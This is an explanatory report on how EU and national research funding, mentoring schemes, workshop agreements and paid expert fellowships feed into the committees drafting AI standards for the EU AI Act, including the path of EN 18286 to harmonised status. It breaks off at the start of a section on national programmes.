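# How publicly funded research consortia influence AI standards

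## What are the AI standards bodies, and why do their texts matter?

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or product, so that many people can do the same thing in the same way. Paper sizes and electrical plugs are familiar examples. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover matters such as what basic terms mean, how to test a system for bias, or what a company should record about its system's behaviour. Following them is voluntary, but some have legal effect in the European Union (EU). A company that follows one of these can claim to have met the corresponding part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

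The AI Act leaves much to standards. Many of its duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. These providers must manage risks, use data of adequate quality and let people oversee the system. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or which measure of accuracy to use. Committees of experts from industry, civil society and academia work out those details.

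Some of the academics also work in research consortia, which are groups of universities, institutes, companies and other bodies that share one public research grant. The EU funds many of them through Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020) and Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027). A collaborative Horizon Europe project normally needs at least three independent organisations from three countries, at least one of them an EU member state, and many projects have a dozen or more organisations. Universities and research institutes typically do most of the research. Companies bring data, software or a product to test the research on, and a hospital or city may host a trial. Consultancies often handle publicity and project management, and a national standards body occasionally joins to advise on standardisation.

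A grant usually lasts three or four years, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A consortium that starts from nothing will often dissolve before a committee finishes the standard it hoped to influence.

### Who drafts and who votes

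The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42. It is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in progress, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The published standards include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI work.

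Europe's counterpart is JTC 21. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical engineering, set it up in June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's description of the committee, the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35. It is meant to adopt international standards where it can, especially those of SC 42, and also to produce European standards that support EU law and values, two aims that sometimes conflict.

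The members of these committees are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany, rather than companies or universities. CEN-CENELEC bring together 34 of these bodies (Euronews, 2025). A national body follows each European or international committee through a mirror committee, a national group that decides the country's position. According to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*, this group sends experts to the European committees and working groups and settles the country's comments on each draft. Luxembourg's group has 28 delegates and follows both JTC 21 and SC 42, so the same people can argue the same point in both. A researcher in Lyon who wants to work on an AI standard therefore starts by applying to AFNOR.

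CEN-CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026), a set of training slides for new committee officers, explains that drafting and voting happen at different levels. On a technical committee such as JTC 21, each country may send up to three delegates, who present the national position and vote. Others may attend without a vote: the Commission, ISO and IEC, liaison organisations, and the four "Annex III organisations", which use EU money to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. To become a liaison, an organisation must fill in a form, pass a check by the CEN-CENELEC management centre, win a four-week ballot of the committee's members and sign an agreement.

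Below the committee are working groups of individual experts, who write the first drafts. JTC 21 has five. Working Group 2, on operational aspects, is probably the most important for the AI Act because it drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the group's convenor comes from Small Business Standards. That organisation, the Annex III organisation for small firms, has no vote in JTC 21, yet it leads the group that writes some of the committee's central texts. Votes matter at the end, but most of the wording exists by then, so any influence from research is more likely to show in the drafts and comments than in the ballots.

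### How an international text becomes a European one

Two agreements connect the European bodies with the international ones so that experts don't have to write everything twice. The Vienna Agreement links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC with IEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement* (2026) lists four ways of working together: exchanging letters and documents, sending representatives to each other's meetings, adopting a text the other side has already published, and developing a common text in parallel.

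Parallel development is the closest form of cooperation. CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)* describes how it works under the Frankfurt Agreement. When IEC opens a new project, the management centre adds it to CENELEC's programme. The two organisations open and close their votes at the same time, and IEC's committee draft for vote goes out together with CENELEC's enquiry. In electrical engineering, 80% of CENELEC standards are identical to IEC publications or derive from them, by CEN-CENELEC's own count.

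National standards bodies vote in both the international and European systems, but only European adoption obliges them to publish a standard. If only ISO or IEC has approved it, each national body can choose whether to publish it. Once CEN or CENELEC adopts the same text, every member must publish it in identical form and withdraw any conflicting national standard, as KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations* explains. If a researcher gets a paragraph into an SC 42 text and JTC 21 adopts that text, the paragraph becomes part of the national standard in 34 countries.

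For the AI Act this route has worked less well than in electrical engineering. The Commission prefers international standards where they match the law, but it examined ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management. Its officials found basic differences between the standard and the Act in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of a management system. In September 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop two of the key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024).

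As a result, the two committees have texts on many of the same subjects. SC 42 has drafts on logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105), and JTC 21 has its own drafts on both. SC 42 has published a series on data quality (ISO/IEC 5259), and JTC 21 is writing a standard on the quality and governance of datasets. The European experts may still draw on the international work, but people who get a concept accepted in SC 42 have to argue for it again in JTC 21 before it helps anyone comply with the AI Act.

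### From a request to a legal effect

The standards with legal effect are harmonised standards. CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI writes these European standards at the Commission's formal request, and the Commission then publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. The EU has used them since 1985, when it began to limit many product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 is their current legal basis. So far, the only standard to have completed this process for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI systems.

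The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission states which legal requirements the standards should cover. It sent the first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version that matched the Act's final text. CEN and CENELEC accepted and passed the work to JTC 21.

A committee then has to open a project for each document through an eight-week ballot. The proposal needs a majority in a weighted vote and a promise from at least five countries to take part actively. The working group then writes the document. Commission officials follow the meetings as "counsellors". Seven had registered for JTC 21 when the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman, five of them from the unit of its AI Office that supervises the Act. They explain the law and point out problems in the drafts, but they do not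 write the text.

The draft then goes to the management centre, which edits it for about five weeks, and to the national bodies, which take about eight more to prepare and translate it. The public enquiry then opens for twelve weeks. Anyone may comment through the national bodies, which run the consultation and turn the comments into a national position. The national bodies also vote on the draft during the enquiry. Approval requires 55% of the votes, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted, so a coalition of many small countries can meet the first threshold and still miss the second.

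The working group and the committee go through the comments, and normally the national bodies vote once more on a final draft under the same two thresholds. The committee may skip this vote if it makes no technical changes, the result of the first vote was good enough, and the assessment against the law was favourable. After a final vote, almost the only changes allowed are corrections of obvious editorial errors. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation.

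A standard does not gain the legal effect as soon as CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission must first assess the text, and for AI it decided to use its own staff at the AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre, instead of hiring outside consultants. The reviewers use a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed for standards in general. They check whether the requirements fit the legislation, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether someone else could repeat the tests and get an objective answer. Under one item, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. That criterion suits toys and lifts better than a quality management standard, which is about how a company organises itself.

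The Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. From that day, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" did not apply during the three months between the standard's adoption and its citation. After rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the Commission also accepts that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference. A member state or the European Parliament can still file a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

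The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 deals with governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company that follows every clause may still have to show by other means that its system is accurate, robust and secure. Companies can also ignore the standard and prove compliance in their own way, but this takes more work and gives them less certainty.

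### Documents with less force

Committees also publish documents that never acquire this effect, and when a research project announces a contribution to "standardisation", the contribution may be to any of these. The table compares the main kinds, drawing on CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables*.

| Document | Who approves it | Usual purpose | Effect on national standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standard (EN) | National bodies, by weighted vote | A settled agreement on requirements or methods | Every national body must publish it and withdraw conflicting standards |
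| Technical specification (TS) | National bodies, by weighted vote | Fast-moving or experimental subjects, or cases where rival solutions need to coexist | Conflicting national standards may stay |
| Technical report (TR) | National bodies, by simple majority | Information and background | None |
| CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA) | The participants in an open workshop | A quick agreement among those with an interest | None |

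Only a European standard can become a harmonised standard. JTC 21's planned technical report 18347, for example, will explain how the AI Act standards fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that 18347 will not lead to presumption of conformity.

National standards bodies have the least say over the CWA. Anyone may join the workshop, including people from outside Europe, and national delegations do not vote on the result. The work takes ten to twelve months on average. If CEN or CENELEC later publish a European standard that conflicts with a CWA, they withdraw the CWA. CEN-CENELEC's guide to these agreements describes them as particularly attractive to European research projects, which must deliver results before their funding ends, and notes that the foreword can name the participants and their organisations. A consortium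 can therefore finish a CWA within its grant period and be named in it. The CWA is then good evidence of the consortium's output, but only weakly suggests that the consortium changed what companies must do under the AI Act.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, which it lists in its public questions and answers on AI standards. The table matches these subjects by title with the JTC 21 texts in Luxembourg's data sheet of July 2026. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

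| Subject of the request | JTC 21 text |
|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284 on datasets; prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record keeping through logging | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, on computer vision |
| Robustness | No text under that title |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
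| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | EN 18286:2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

Luxembourg's list covers only major projects, so a draft on robustness may exist outside it. SC 42 has published a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Coverage of accuracy also looks patchy. The draft in the table concerns systems that analyse images, while SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 23282 for systems that process language.

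Outsiders can already buy some of the drafts. Slovenian editions of the logging and cybersecurity drafts are dated 1 July 2026, and the online shop iTeh Standards sells both *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). JTC 21 also works on standards outside the Commission's request, which may still be useful and may draw on research. In 2026 it published EN 18274, on the skills of professional AI ethicists, and it is drafting another text on the environmental impact of AI systems.

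### Missed deadlines and a changed law

JTC 21 had two years to write standards of a kind that usually takes committees three to five, as its managers pointed out in *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*. The Commission's first deadline was April 2025. That month, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would run into 2026 because the drafts still had to go through editing, assessment, consultation and votes. The 2025 request moved the deadline to August 2025, and the committee missed that one too.

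Slow procedure explains part of the delay, but the drafts also had problems. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them against the checklist. They found faults in the level of detail of the technical requirements, the relationships between the standards, and the standards' structure and scope. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" as a substitute, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. CEN and CENELEC instead adopted an exceptional package of measures in October 2025 to speed up the work, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports.

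The EU eventually amended the AI Act to accommodate late standards. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, its high-risk rules were due to apply after two or three years, depending on the system, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, or Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. Its opening recitals list the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

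The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026. At that point, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act, and the rest were still in development. There is no sign that a second has followed. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

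Partly because of the delays, the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation in October 2026, which it expects to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal sets clearer deadlines and rules on when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. European and national standards bodies would have to do more to include academia, small firms and civil society. Parliament and the member states in the Council still have to agree, so for now a research consortium that wants to influence an AI Act standard has to work with the existing committees.

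## By what routes does EU research money reach a standards committee?

EU research money reaches a standards committee mostly by paying for people's time. A Horizon grant can pay a university researcher to read drafts, comment on them and travel to meetings, and a few Horizon grants exist only to help other people do this. The money does not give researchers a vote, because votes belong to the national bodies. The possible routes are a task in a research grant, a liaison with the committee, a proposal for a new standard, a CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA), a workshop held by the Commission's own scientists, or a payment to an individual expert.

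### Tasks in research grants

The Commission's work programmes for Horizon Europe list the topics that consortia can apply for. *Bridging Research, Innovation & Standardization* (2026), a set of CEN-CENELEC training slides, reports that about a quarter of the topics in the 2025 work programme were relevant to standardisation. CEN-CENELEC counted 42 calls that referred to standardisation in the part of the programme for digital technology, industry and space, and 42 in the part for climate, energy and transport.

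A consortium that applies for one of these topics promises some standardisation work in its proposal, and has to do that work if it wins. The amount depends on the topic's wording. Some topics require only a report on the potential for standardisation, which committee members may never read. Others call for a contribution to European standards "where relevant", or for partners who have already taken part in the relevant committees. Such partners make a real contribution more likely because they already know which drafts are open and who is editing them.

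Projects can also be late to identify the relevant committees. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation*, by Caetano and Amirabdollahian, describes three workshops in June and July 2024 at which EU-funded projects discussed their standards work. One of the projects was MobiSpaces, a consortium of 25 partners building a data platform for city and sea transport. The 36-month project started in September 2022. Almost two years in, the team was still working out which working groups and committees were relevant, and planned to approach the ones on AI afterwards. On that schedule, its grant ran out in August 2025, about eleven months before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

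KINAITICS, a project on AI and cybersecurity in critical infrastructure such as railways, had a similar experience. It began looking for relevant standards work after feedback from the Commission, and described this to the workshop 18 months into the project. Two projects are too few to represent the hundreds of others, but both had a consortium, a budget and an interest in standards, and neither had become an established participant in a committee by the middle of its grant.

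The Commission has tried to change researchers' habits as well as their contracts. In March 2023 it adopted a Code of Practice on standardisation, which recommends ways for researchers to use standards in their projects. CEN-CENELEC refers new committee officers to it. The Code is a recommendation, so a university can ignore it without breaking a rule or losing a grant.

Researchers also have a career reason to stay away from standards committees, because universities usually reward papers, and two years of comments on a draft standard don't produce one. CEN-CENELEC now give annual awards to researchers and projects that contribute to standards. They also publish the bibliographies of the standards they develop themselves, so researchers can point to standards that cite their work. Such a citation is a small reward compared with a journal article, but the bibliographies show publicly the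 research that drafters had available.

### Mentoring from HSbooster.eu

HSbooster.eu was a Horizon Europe project that helped other EU projects with their standardisation work. According to *Final Standards Impact Report*, by Mahdi, Pandit and colleagues, it began in April 2022 and closed in March 2025, after the EU had extended it twice, the second time with extra money. A research project could apply at any time. HSbooster.eu then matched it with a standards expert, who looked at its results, found the committees that might want them and advised the project on how to approach those committees.

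HSbooster.eu reached many projects but gave them little money. According to its own report to the EU, *Standardisation Booster for H2020 & HE research results*, on CORDIS (the EU's public database of research projects), it mentored more than 300 projects. It passed on €30,000 to projects for developing and adopting standards, or about €100 per mentored project. It also delivered 196 "premium" services, mostly longer consultations, three of which helped a project with a CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA). It engaged 204 experts, of whom 92 delivered a service.

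Of the two mentored AI projects, KINAITICS received recommendations and introductions to working groups and experts. MobiSpaces received an online tool for navigating standards and a report on relevant EU data policies, standards and data models. Both projects still had to find the time and money to join a committee themselves.

When HSbooster.eu polled participants at its AI workshops, 25 people said which broad areas of AI standardisation they knew, but only ten answered the questions about specific standards. Some wrote in "lack of resources", "lack of training" and access to technical committees as obstacles. Mentoring helps with training and, through introductions, a little with access, but it does not provide the money for a postdoctoral researcher to attend meetings for three years.

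All of these figures come from HSbooster.eu, and they count services delivered. A project that had a mentor, a report and a webinar would be counted among the 300 even if it never sent a committee a comment. The programme's report to the EU does not say how many clauses committees accepted from mentored projects.

A successor, HS Booster II, started on 1 April 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *New project launch*. Trust-IT Services, an Italian company, coordinates it, and CEN takes part, which could give projects closer contact with the committees. HS Booster II also accepts projects funded by national governments, while the first programme served only those with Horizon grants.

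### Joining, liaising and proposing

The simplest way for a consortium to take part is to send one of its researchers to the mirror committee in that researcher's country. The grant pays for the researcher's time, and the national body can then appoint the researcher to a JTC 21 working group. CEN-CENELEC recommend this when a standard already in development is crucial to the project. However, the researcher speaks as a national expert and has to persuade colleagues at home as well as in Brussels. A consortium with partners in eight countries may need to make the same case in each country's mirror committee.

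A project liaison avoids some of that repetition. The consortium itself attends the technical committee's meetings and comments on drafts, but has no vote. It must first go through the same application, check and ballot as any other liaison, and it has to pay. CEN-CENELEC therefore advise a liaison only if the committee will be developing a related standard while the project is running. A consortium that spends its first year on research and its second on choosing a committee will get little from a liaison. The liaison also lasts only as long as the consortium. An association can hold one for longer because its members remain after a grant ends, so researchers who belong to a suitable association may do better to work through it.

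When no suitable standard exists, partners can write up the gap and propose a new standard or a change to an old one, usually with the help of a national body. The proposal must then pass the committee's ballot, and five countries must be willing to work on it. This is demanding for JTC 21, which is already late with the ten subjects the Commission ordered.

Some proposals outside that order do become standards. Alessio Tartaro, a doctoral candidate at the University of Sassari, worked on a standard for the skills of AI ethicists. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of experts whom the EU has paid, includes Tartaro's funded proposals, and their titles show the standard moving from a preliminary item to a formal proposal and then to a working draft. The first call for that funding opened in May 2023 and the standard came out in 2026 as EN 18274, so even a fairly uncontroversial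 text with no legal duty behind it took about as long as a whole research grant.

### Why projects choose workshop agreements

Many projects write a CEN-CENELEC Workshop Agreement (CWA) instead of going through the committees. The partners choose a result that others could use, and a national standards body or the CEN-CENELEC management centre acts as secretariat. The participants draft the text under formal rules, circulate it for comment and approve it themselves. CEN-CENELEC call CWAs the "most appropriate and feasible" document for a project to develop during its lifetime.

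Suppose a 36-month project has its first solid results after 18 months, which is fairly quick for research that needs data, software and a trial. That leaves enough time to complete a workshop, which takes ten to twelve months, but not a European standard, which takes three to five years.

| Month of the project | Consortium | If it chose a CWA | If it proposed a European standard |
|---|---|---|---|
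| 1 | Grant begins | | |
| 18 | First solid results | Workshop opens | Committee votes on the proposal |
| 28 to 30 | Trials and final reports | Participants approve the CWA | Working group is drafting |
| 36 | Grant ends | CWA is available | Working group is still drafting |
| 54 | No funding for 18 months | | Standard appears, if it took three years |
| 78 | No funding for three and a half years | | Standard appears, if it took five years |

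The consortium would see a European standard published before its funding ended only if it proposed the standard in the first month, before it had any results, and the committee finished in the minimum time.

The later stages of a standard can matter as much as the first draft. In the example, the public enquiry would probably open after month 42 even on the fast schedule. If a large company then asked to remove a test the project had designed, nobody on the project would have paid hours left to defend it. A research institute with permanent staff might keep its expert on the committee anyway, but a researcher on a three-year contract would probably have moved to another job.

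The timing is easier if a committee has already started work. A project that began in 2024 could have commented on several drafts JTC 21 was already writing before the project's grant ended. Such a project needs to know about the draft when it applies for funding, and to have useful comments before its own trials finish. It can then influence the draft, but has less chance to decide which documents the committee writes.

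CEN-CENELEC present a CWA as a way to prepare for committee work, test whether anyone is interested and "meet an immediate need not covered by any Technical committee". Few needs under the AI Act fit that last description, because JTC 21 already covers most of what the law requires. A consortium with a new method for testing human oversight could write a CWA on it, but the working group that drafts prEN 18229-3 would have no duty to use it.

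None of the six example CWAs that CEN-CENELEC chose for their training slides concerns compliance with the AI Act, which suggests that projects find CWAs more useful in other areas. One, from the EU project CircThread, gives guidelines for digital product passports. Another, from the TRICK project, covers data collection in textile supply chains. The other four deal with data transactions, industrial maintenance, the resilience of transport infrastructure, and robots that spray concrete.

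### The Joint Research Centre's workshops

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, holds an annual workshop with CEN and CENELEC called Putting Science Into Standards. The centre's scientists propose topics and the three organisations pick one (Joint Research Centre, 2022). Researchers, regulators, companies and standards experts then list the standards the field needs and turn the list into proposed actions for technical committees.

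CEN and CENELEC use quantum technology as their example when promoting these workshops. They held one in March 2019, a few months after the EU had launched a large quantum research programme. OpenQKD, a Horizon 2020 project on quantum encryption, started that September. CEN and CENELEC formed a focus group in June 2020, and OpenQKD published a standardisation roadmap that December. A full European committee, JTC 22, followed in March 2023, and an international one in January 2024. This sequence shows research projects working on the agenda before a committee existed, when there was less competing text to displace. It doesn't prove that the workshop caused the committees, since governments and companies had their own reasons to want quantum standards.

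In AI, by contrast, JTC 21 was already a year old when the three organisations held their two-day workshop in June 2022. More than 178 people from 36 countries attended. The workshop covered the quality of the data that developers use to build AI systems, especially how to keep bias out of it. At least one research consortium, the EU-funded AI4Media project on AI in the media, ran a session on social media, content moderation and recommender systems (AI4Media, 2022). Symeon Papadopoulos of the Greek research institute CERTH-ITI chaired it.

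The Joint Research Centre published the workshop's results that year in *Data Quality Requirements for Inclusive, Non-Biased and Trustworthy AI* (Balahur, Jenet and colleagues, 2022). CEN-CENELEC's 2024 technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (CEN/CLC/TR 18115) has a chapter on the Joint Research Centre's research and on data standards. One of its sections, about two pages long, has the same title as the workshop and the 2022 publication.

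This is better evidence than most projects can offer, because anyone can trace the path from the event to the published document. However, the document is a technical report, so it cannot give presumption of conformity. The draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, could eventually do so.

The Joint Research Centre can influence a standard at more stages than an ordinary consortium can. Its staff helped the Commission monitor work on the AI Act standards, and CEN and CENELEC treated them as a "European Institutional Stakeholder", the Commission told the Ombudsman. The AI Office can also call on them when it assesses finished standards. The Centre can therefore help choose a research question, bring the answer to the people writing the standard, and later advise on whether the text is good enough. A university consortium can usually do only the second of these, and only during its grant.

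### StandICT.eu and the payment of individual experts

StandICT.eu, a series of Horizon projects, pays individual experts to take part in standards work on information and communication technology (ICT). The EU gives a grant to a small consortium, which passes money on to the experts, whom it calls fellows, through open calls. The EU calls this cascade funding.

Trust-IT Services, which also coordinates HS Booster II, has led StandICT.eu since its first edition (2018–2019). The current consortium has seven partners, including Dublin City University, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, and the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms. The consortium also has a subcontract with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to CORDIS's *Steps to unify Europe's digital future*. The Commission has planned another call for 2027, and CORDIS lists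 all four editions as work that applicants should take into account.

The next table covers the three later editions. Its figures come from StandICT.eu's totals, its results for *Open Call 1* and *Open Call 2*, and the project's CORDIS entries, including *Reinforcing European presence in the international standardisation landscape*. The number of fellowships for the 2023 edition is calculated from the success rate StandICT.eu gives.

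| Edition | Money for experts | Calls | Applications | Fellowships | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StandICT.eu 2023 (2020 to 2023) | About €3 million | 10 planned | 693 | About 333 | Not given |
| StandICT.eu 2026 (2023 to 2025) | €2.9 million | 9 | 961 | 342 | 66 |
| StandICT.eu 2029 (first two calls) | €1.3 million of €4.2 million | 2 of 6 | 308 | 153 | 49 |

StandICT.eu has awarded at least 115 fellowships on AI since 2023. If AI fellows received the average amount, they shared about €1 million, a tiny part of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget of €93.5 billion. A single collaborative research project can cost several times as much as all these fellowships combined.

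Under the current rules, a long StandICT.eu fellowship pays up to €10,000 for as much as nine months of work, such as chairing a group or following a standard through several drafts. The programme's previous edition paid the same maximum for six months. A short fellowship pays up to €5,000 for three months. Nobody can receive more than €50,000 over the current edition's three years, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Calls fellowship programme*. Organisations can separately apply for up to €50,000 to hold an international standards meeting in Europe.

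The money can cover working time, travel, event fees and membership of a standards organisation. The previous edition capped working time at €450 a day (StandICT.eu, *Guidelines for Applicants to Fellowship*, 2024). At that rate, €10,000 buys about 22 days, or two and a half days a month over nine months, if the fellow never travels. An expert who edits a standard probably needs more time, so the fellowship works best as a supplement to a salary or consultancy income.

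Fellows on the 2024 terms received a lump sum and did not have to submit timesheets or invoices. Those with long fellowships wrote an interim report after three months and a final one after six, and StandICT.eu normally paid them at the end, after validating the results. Fellows could not use the money for activities that an EU or national research project already supported. This rule prevents double payment and makes a fellowship useful to a researcher whose grant has just ended.

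StandICT.eu chooses fellows through calls that each stay open for about 60 days. Under the 2024 rules, three outside evaluators scored every eligible application from 1 to 10, and a fourth checked the quality of the review. The soundness of the proposal and its likely impact on standards counted for 30% of the score, technical excellence and relevance for another 30%, the applicant's experience for 20%, and value for money for 20%. Unsuccessful applicants could complain about the procedure but not about the evaluators' judgement.

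The evaluators come from the same community as the applicants. In its *External Pool of Evaluators*, StandICT.eu asks for people who have been active in ICT standards within the past 12 to 18 months, for example as chairs or convenors. Evaluators earn €450 a day and must leave the pool before they can apply for a fellowship. They can tell a useful proposal from a vague one, but they may also favour colleagues whose work they know. The marks applicants receive for experience give established experts a further advantage.

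The results of one early call fit that worry. In autumn 2023 StandICT.eu funded 37 of 83 eligible applications, and only five of the 37 fellows were new to the programme, according to StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows* (2024). Newcomers' share of fellows has since risen, to 35% in the first call of the current edition and 49% in the second. The previous edition also ran a mentoring scheme, which selected more than 90 newcomers and 110 experienced mentors, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The legacy of StandICT.eu 2026*.

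Repeat funding has an advantage, because work on a standard lasts longer than any one fellowship. Lauriane Aufrant of Inria, France's national computer science institute, won four fellowships in the previous edition. In StandICT.eu's profile, Aufrant describes submitting comments in a ballot and then pressing the working group to discuss what small firms need from the quality management standard, which it did. This is Aufrant's own account, but it describes a specific action on a specific text, which is rare in this material.

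Universities and research institutes employed 99 of the 342 AI fellows in the previous edition, or 29%. Small firms employed 109, and IT consultancies or developers 85. StandICT.eu presents the academic figure as growth from 79 in the edition before that. But the academic share was 21% and 23% in the two calls of 2025 and 2026, so the growth may not have lasted. Large companies, which can pay for their own experts, had only 3% and 4% in those calls.

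These figures cover every topic, from blockchain to smart grids, and StandICT.eu doesn't publish a breakdown for AI. The individual profiles show a similar mixture. Besides Aufrant and Tartaro, the academic fellows include Carlos Zednik of Eindhoven University of Technology, who contributed to an international document on explainable AI, and Rami Mochaourab of the Swedish research institute RISE. Others, such as Enrico Panai of Sardus France and Francisco Medeiros-Filho of FM Tech Consult, work for small companies or for themselves. Panai and Medeiros-Filho each won five fellowships in the previous edition.

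Some fellows fit more than one category. Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi belongs to an Italian consortium of university computer science departments and co-founded a company, DEXAI. StandICT.eu's statistics have no separate category for test laboratories. The closest example of one among the profiles is probably Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit where Jurriaan Parie tests AI systems for bias. Parie used the money to attend four JTC 21 working groups and meetings at the Dutch standards body.

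Several fellows hold positions with influence over the text, including the convenors of at least two of JTC 21's five working groups. StandICT.eu funded Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, of the German company neurocat, to convene Working Group 5, which handles cybersecurity. StandICT.eu records that it also gave a fellowship to Emilia Tantar, the convenor of Working Group 2, for the standard on conformity assessment, and that it paid Luca Nannini of Piccadilly Labs to co-edit prEN 18229, the group of drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight. Horizon money therefore reaches the people who write the AI Act standards, but many of them are consultants, and the money pays for standards work rather than research.

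StandICT.eu used the second call of its current edition, open from 23 February to 24 April 2026, to support the delayed AI Act standards for high-risk AI. The EU's notice of the call, *StandICT Open Call 2* on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, listed almost all the subjects of the Commission's standardisation request as priorities and called datasets, transparency, robustness and human oversight particularly urgent.

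The change of emphasis raised the number of AI fellowships from 15 of 75 in the previous call to 34 of 78. The call was less competitive overall, with applications down from 165 to 143 and the score needed for funding down from 7.29 to 7.04. The 78 fellows received €675,953 in total, so the AI fellows received about €295,000 if they were paid at the average rate.

The call came late in the standards' development. StandICT.eu takes about 35 days to evaluate applications, so most fellows learned the result around June 2026. By July, CEN and CENELEC had adopted EN 18286, and the drafts on logging and cybersecurity were on sale. The fellows could still help settle comments, slow work that committees struggle to staff, but they had less chance to decide what the standards should contain.

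StandICT.eu credits fellows from its previous edition with 243 contributions to new standards, 84 to revisions and 47 new working groups. Fellows describe such contributions in final reports that they must submit before they are paid, so they have a reason to overstate their work. A contribution may be a whole chapter or a few comments, and the totals don't show how many the committees accepted.

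Some of the totals are also imprecise. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a partner in the project, writes that almost half of the funded experts held leadership roles, but StandICT.eu's own page lists 82 chairs and convenors among 342 fellowships (24%). The Alliance also gives a total since 2018 of more than €7 million for over 900 experts, which probably counts people again each time they win funding. StandICT.eu's public list of AI fellows has 263 entries, though the official count for the previous edition is 66. One entry is for Sebastian Posth, who worked only on a code for identifying digital media content.

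The link from fellows back to research projects is weaker still. For the autumn 2023 call, StandICT.eu published a table of 15 EU projects related to the fellows' work. Most concern energy, and others concern health, quantum technology and the internet. At least four fellows from that call (Aufrant, Panai, Parie and Medeiros-Filho) worked on the AI Act standards, but the table does not link any of them to a research project.

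## What have national research programmes added?

A national government can influence a standards committee more directly than the EU can, because it can fund both the research and the national body that appoints experts and votes. France has openly funded both. Germany has brought its standards bodies into research projects, while Ireland and the United Kingdom have worked mainly through research institutes. In the United States, government scientists write early drafts for standards bodies to take over.

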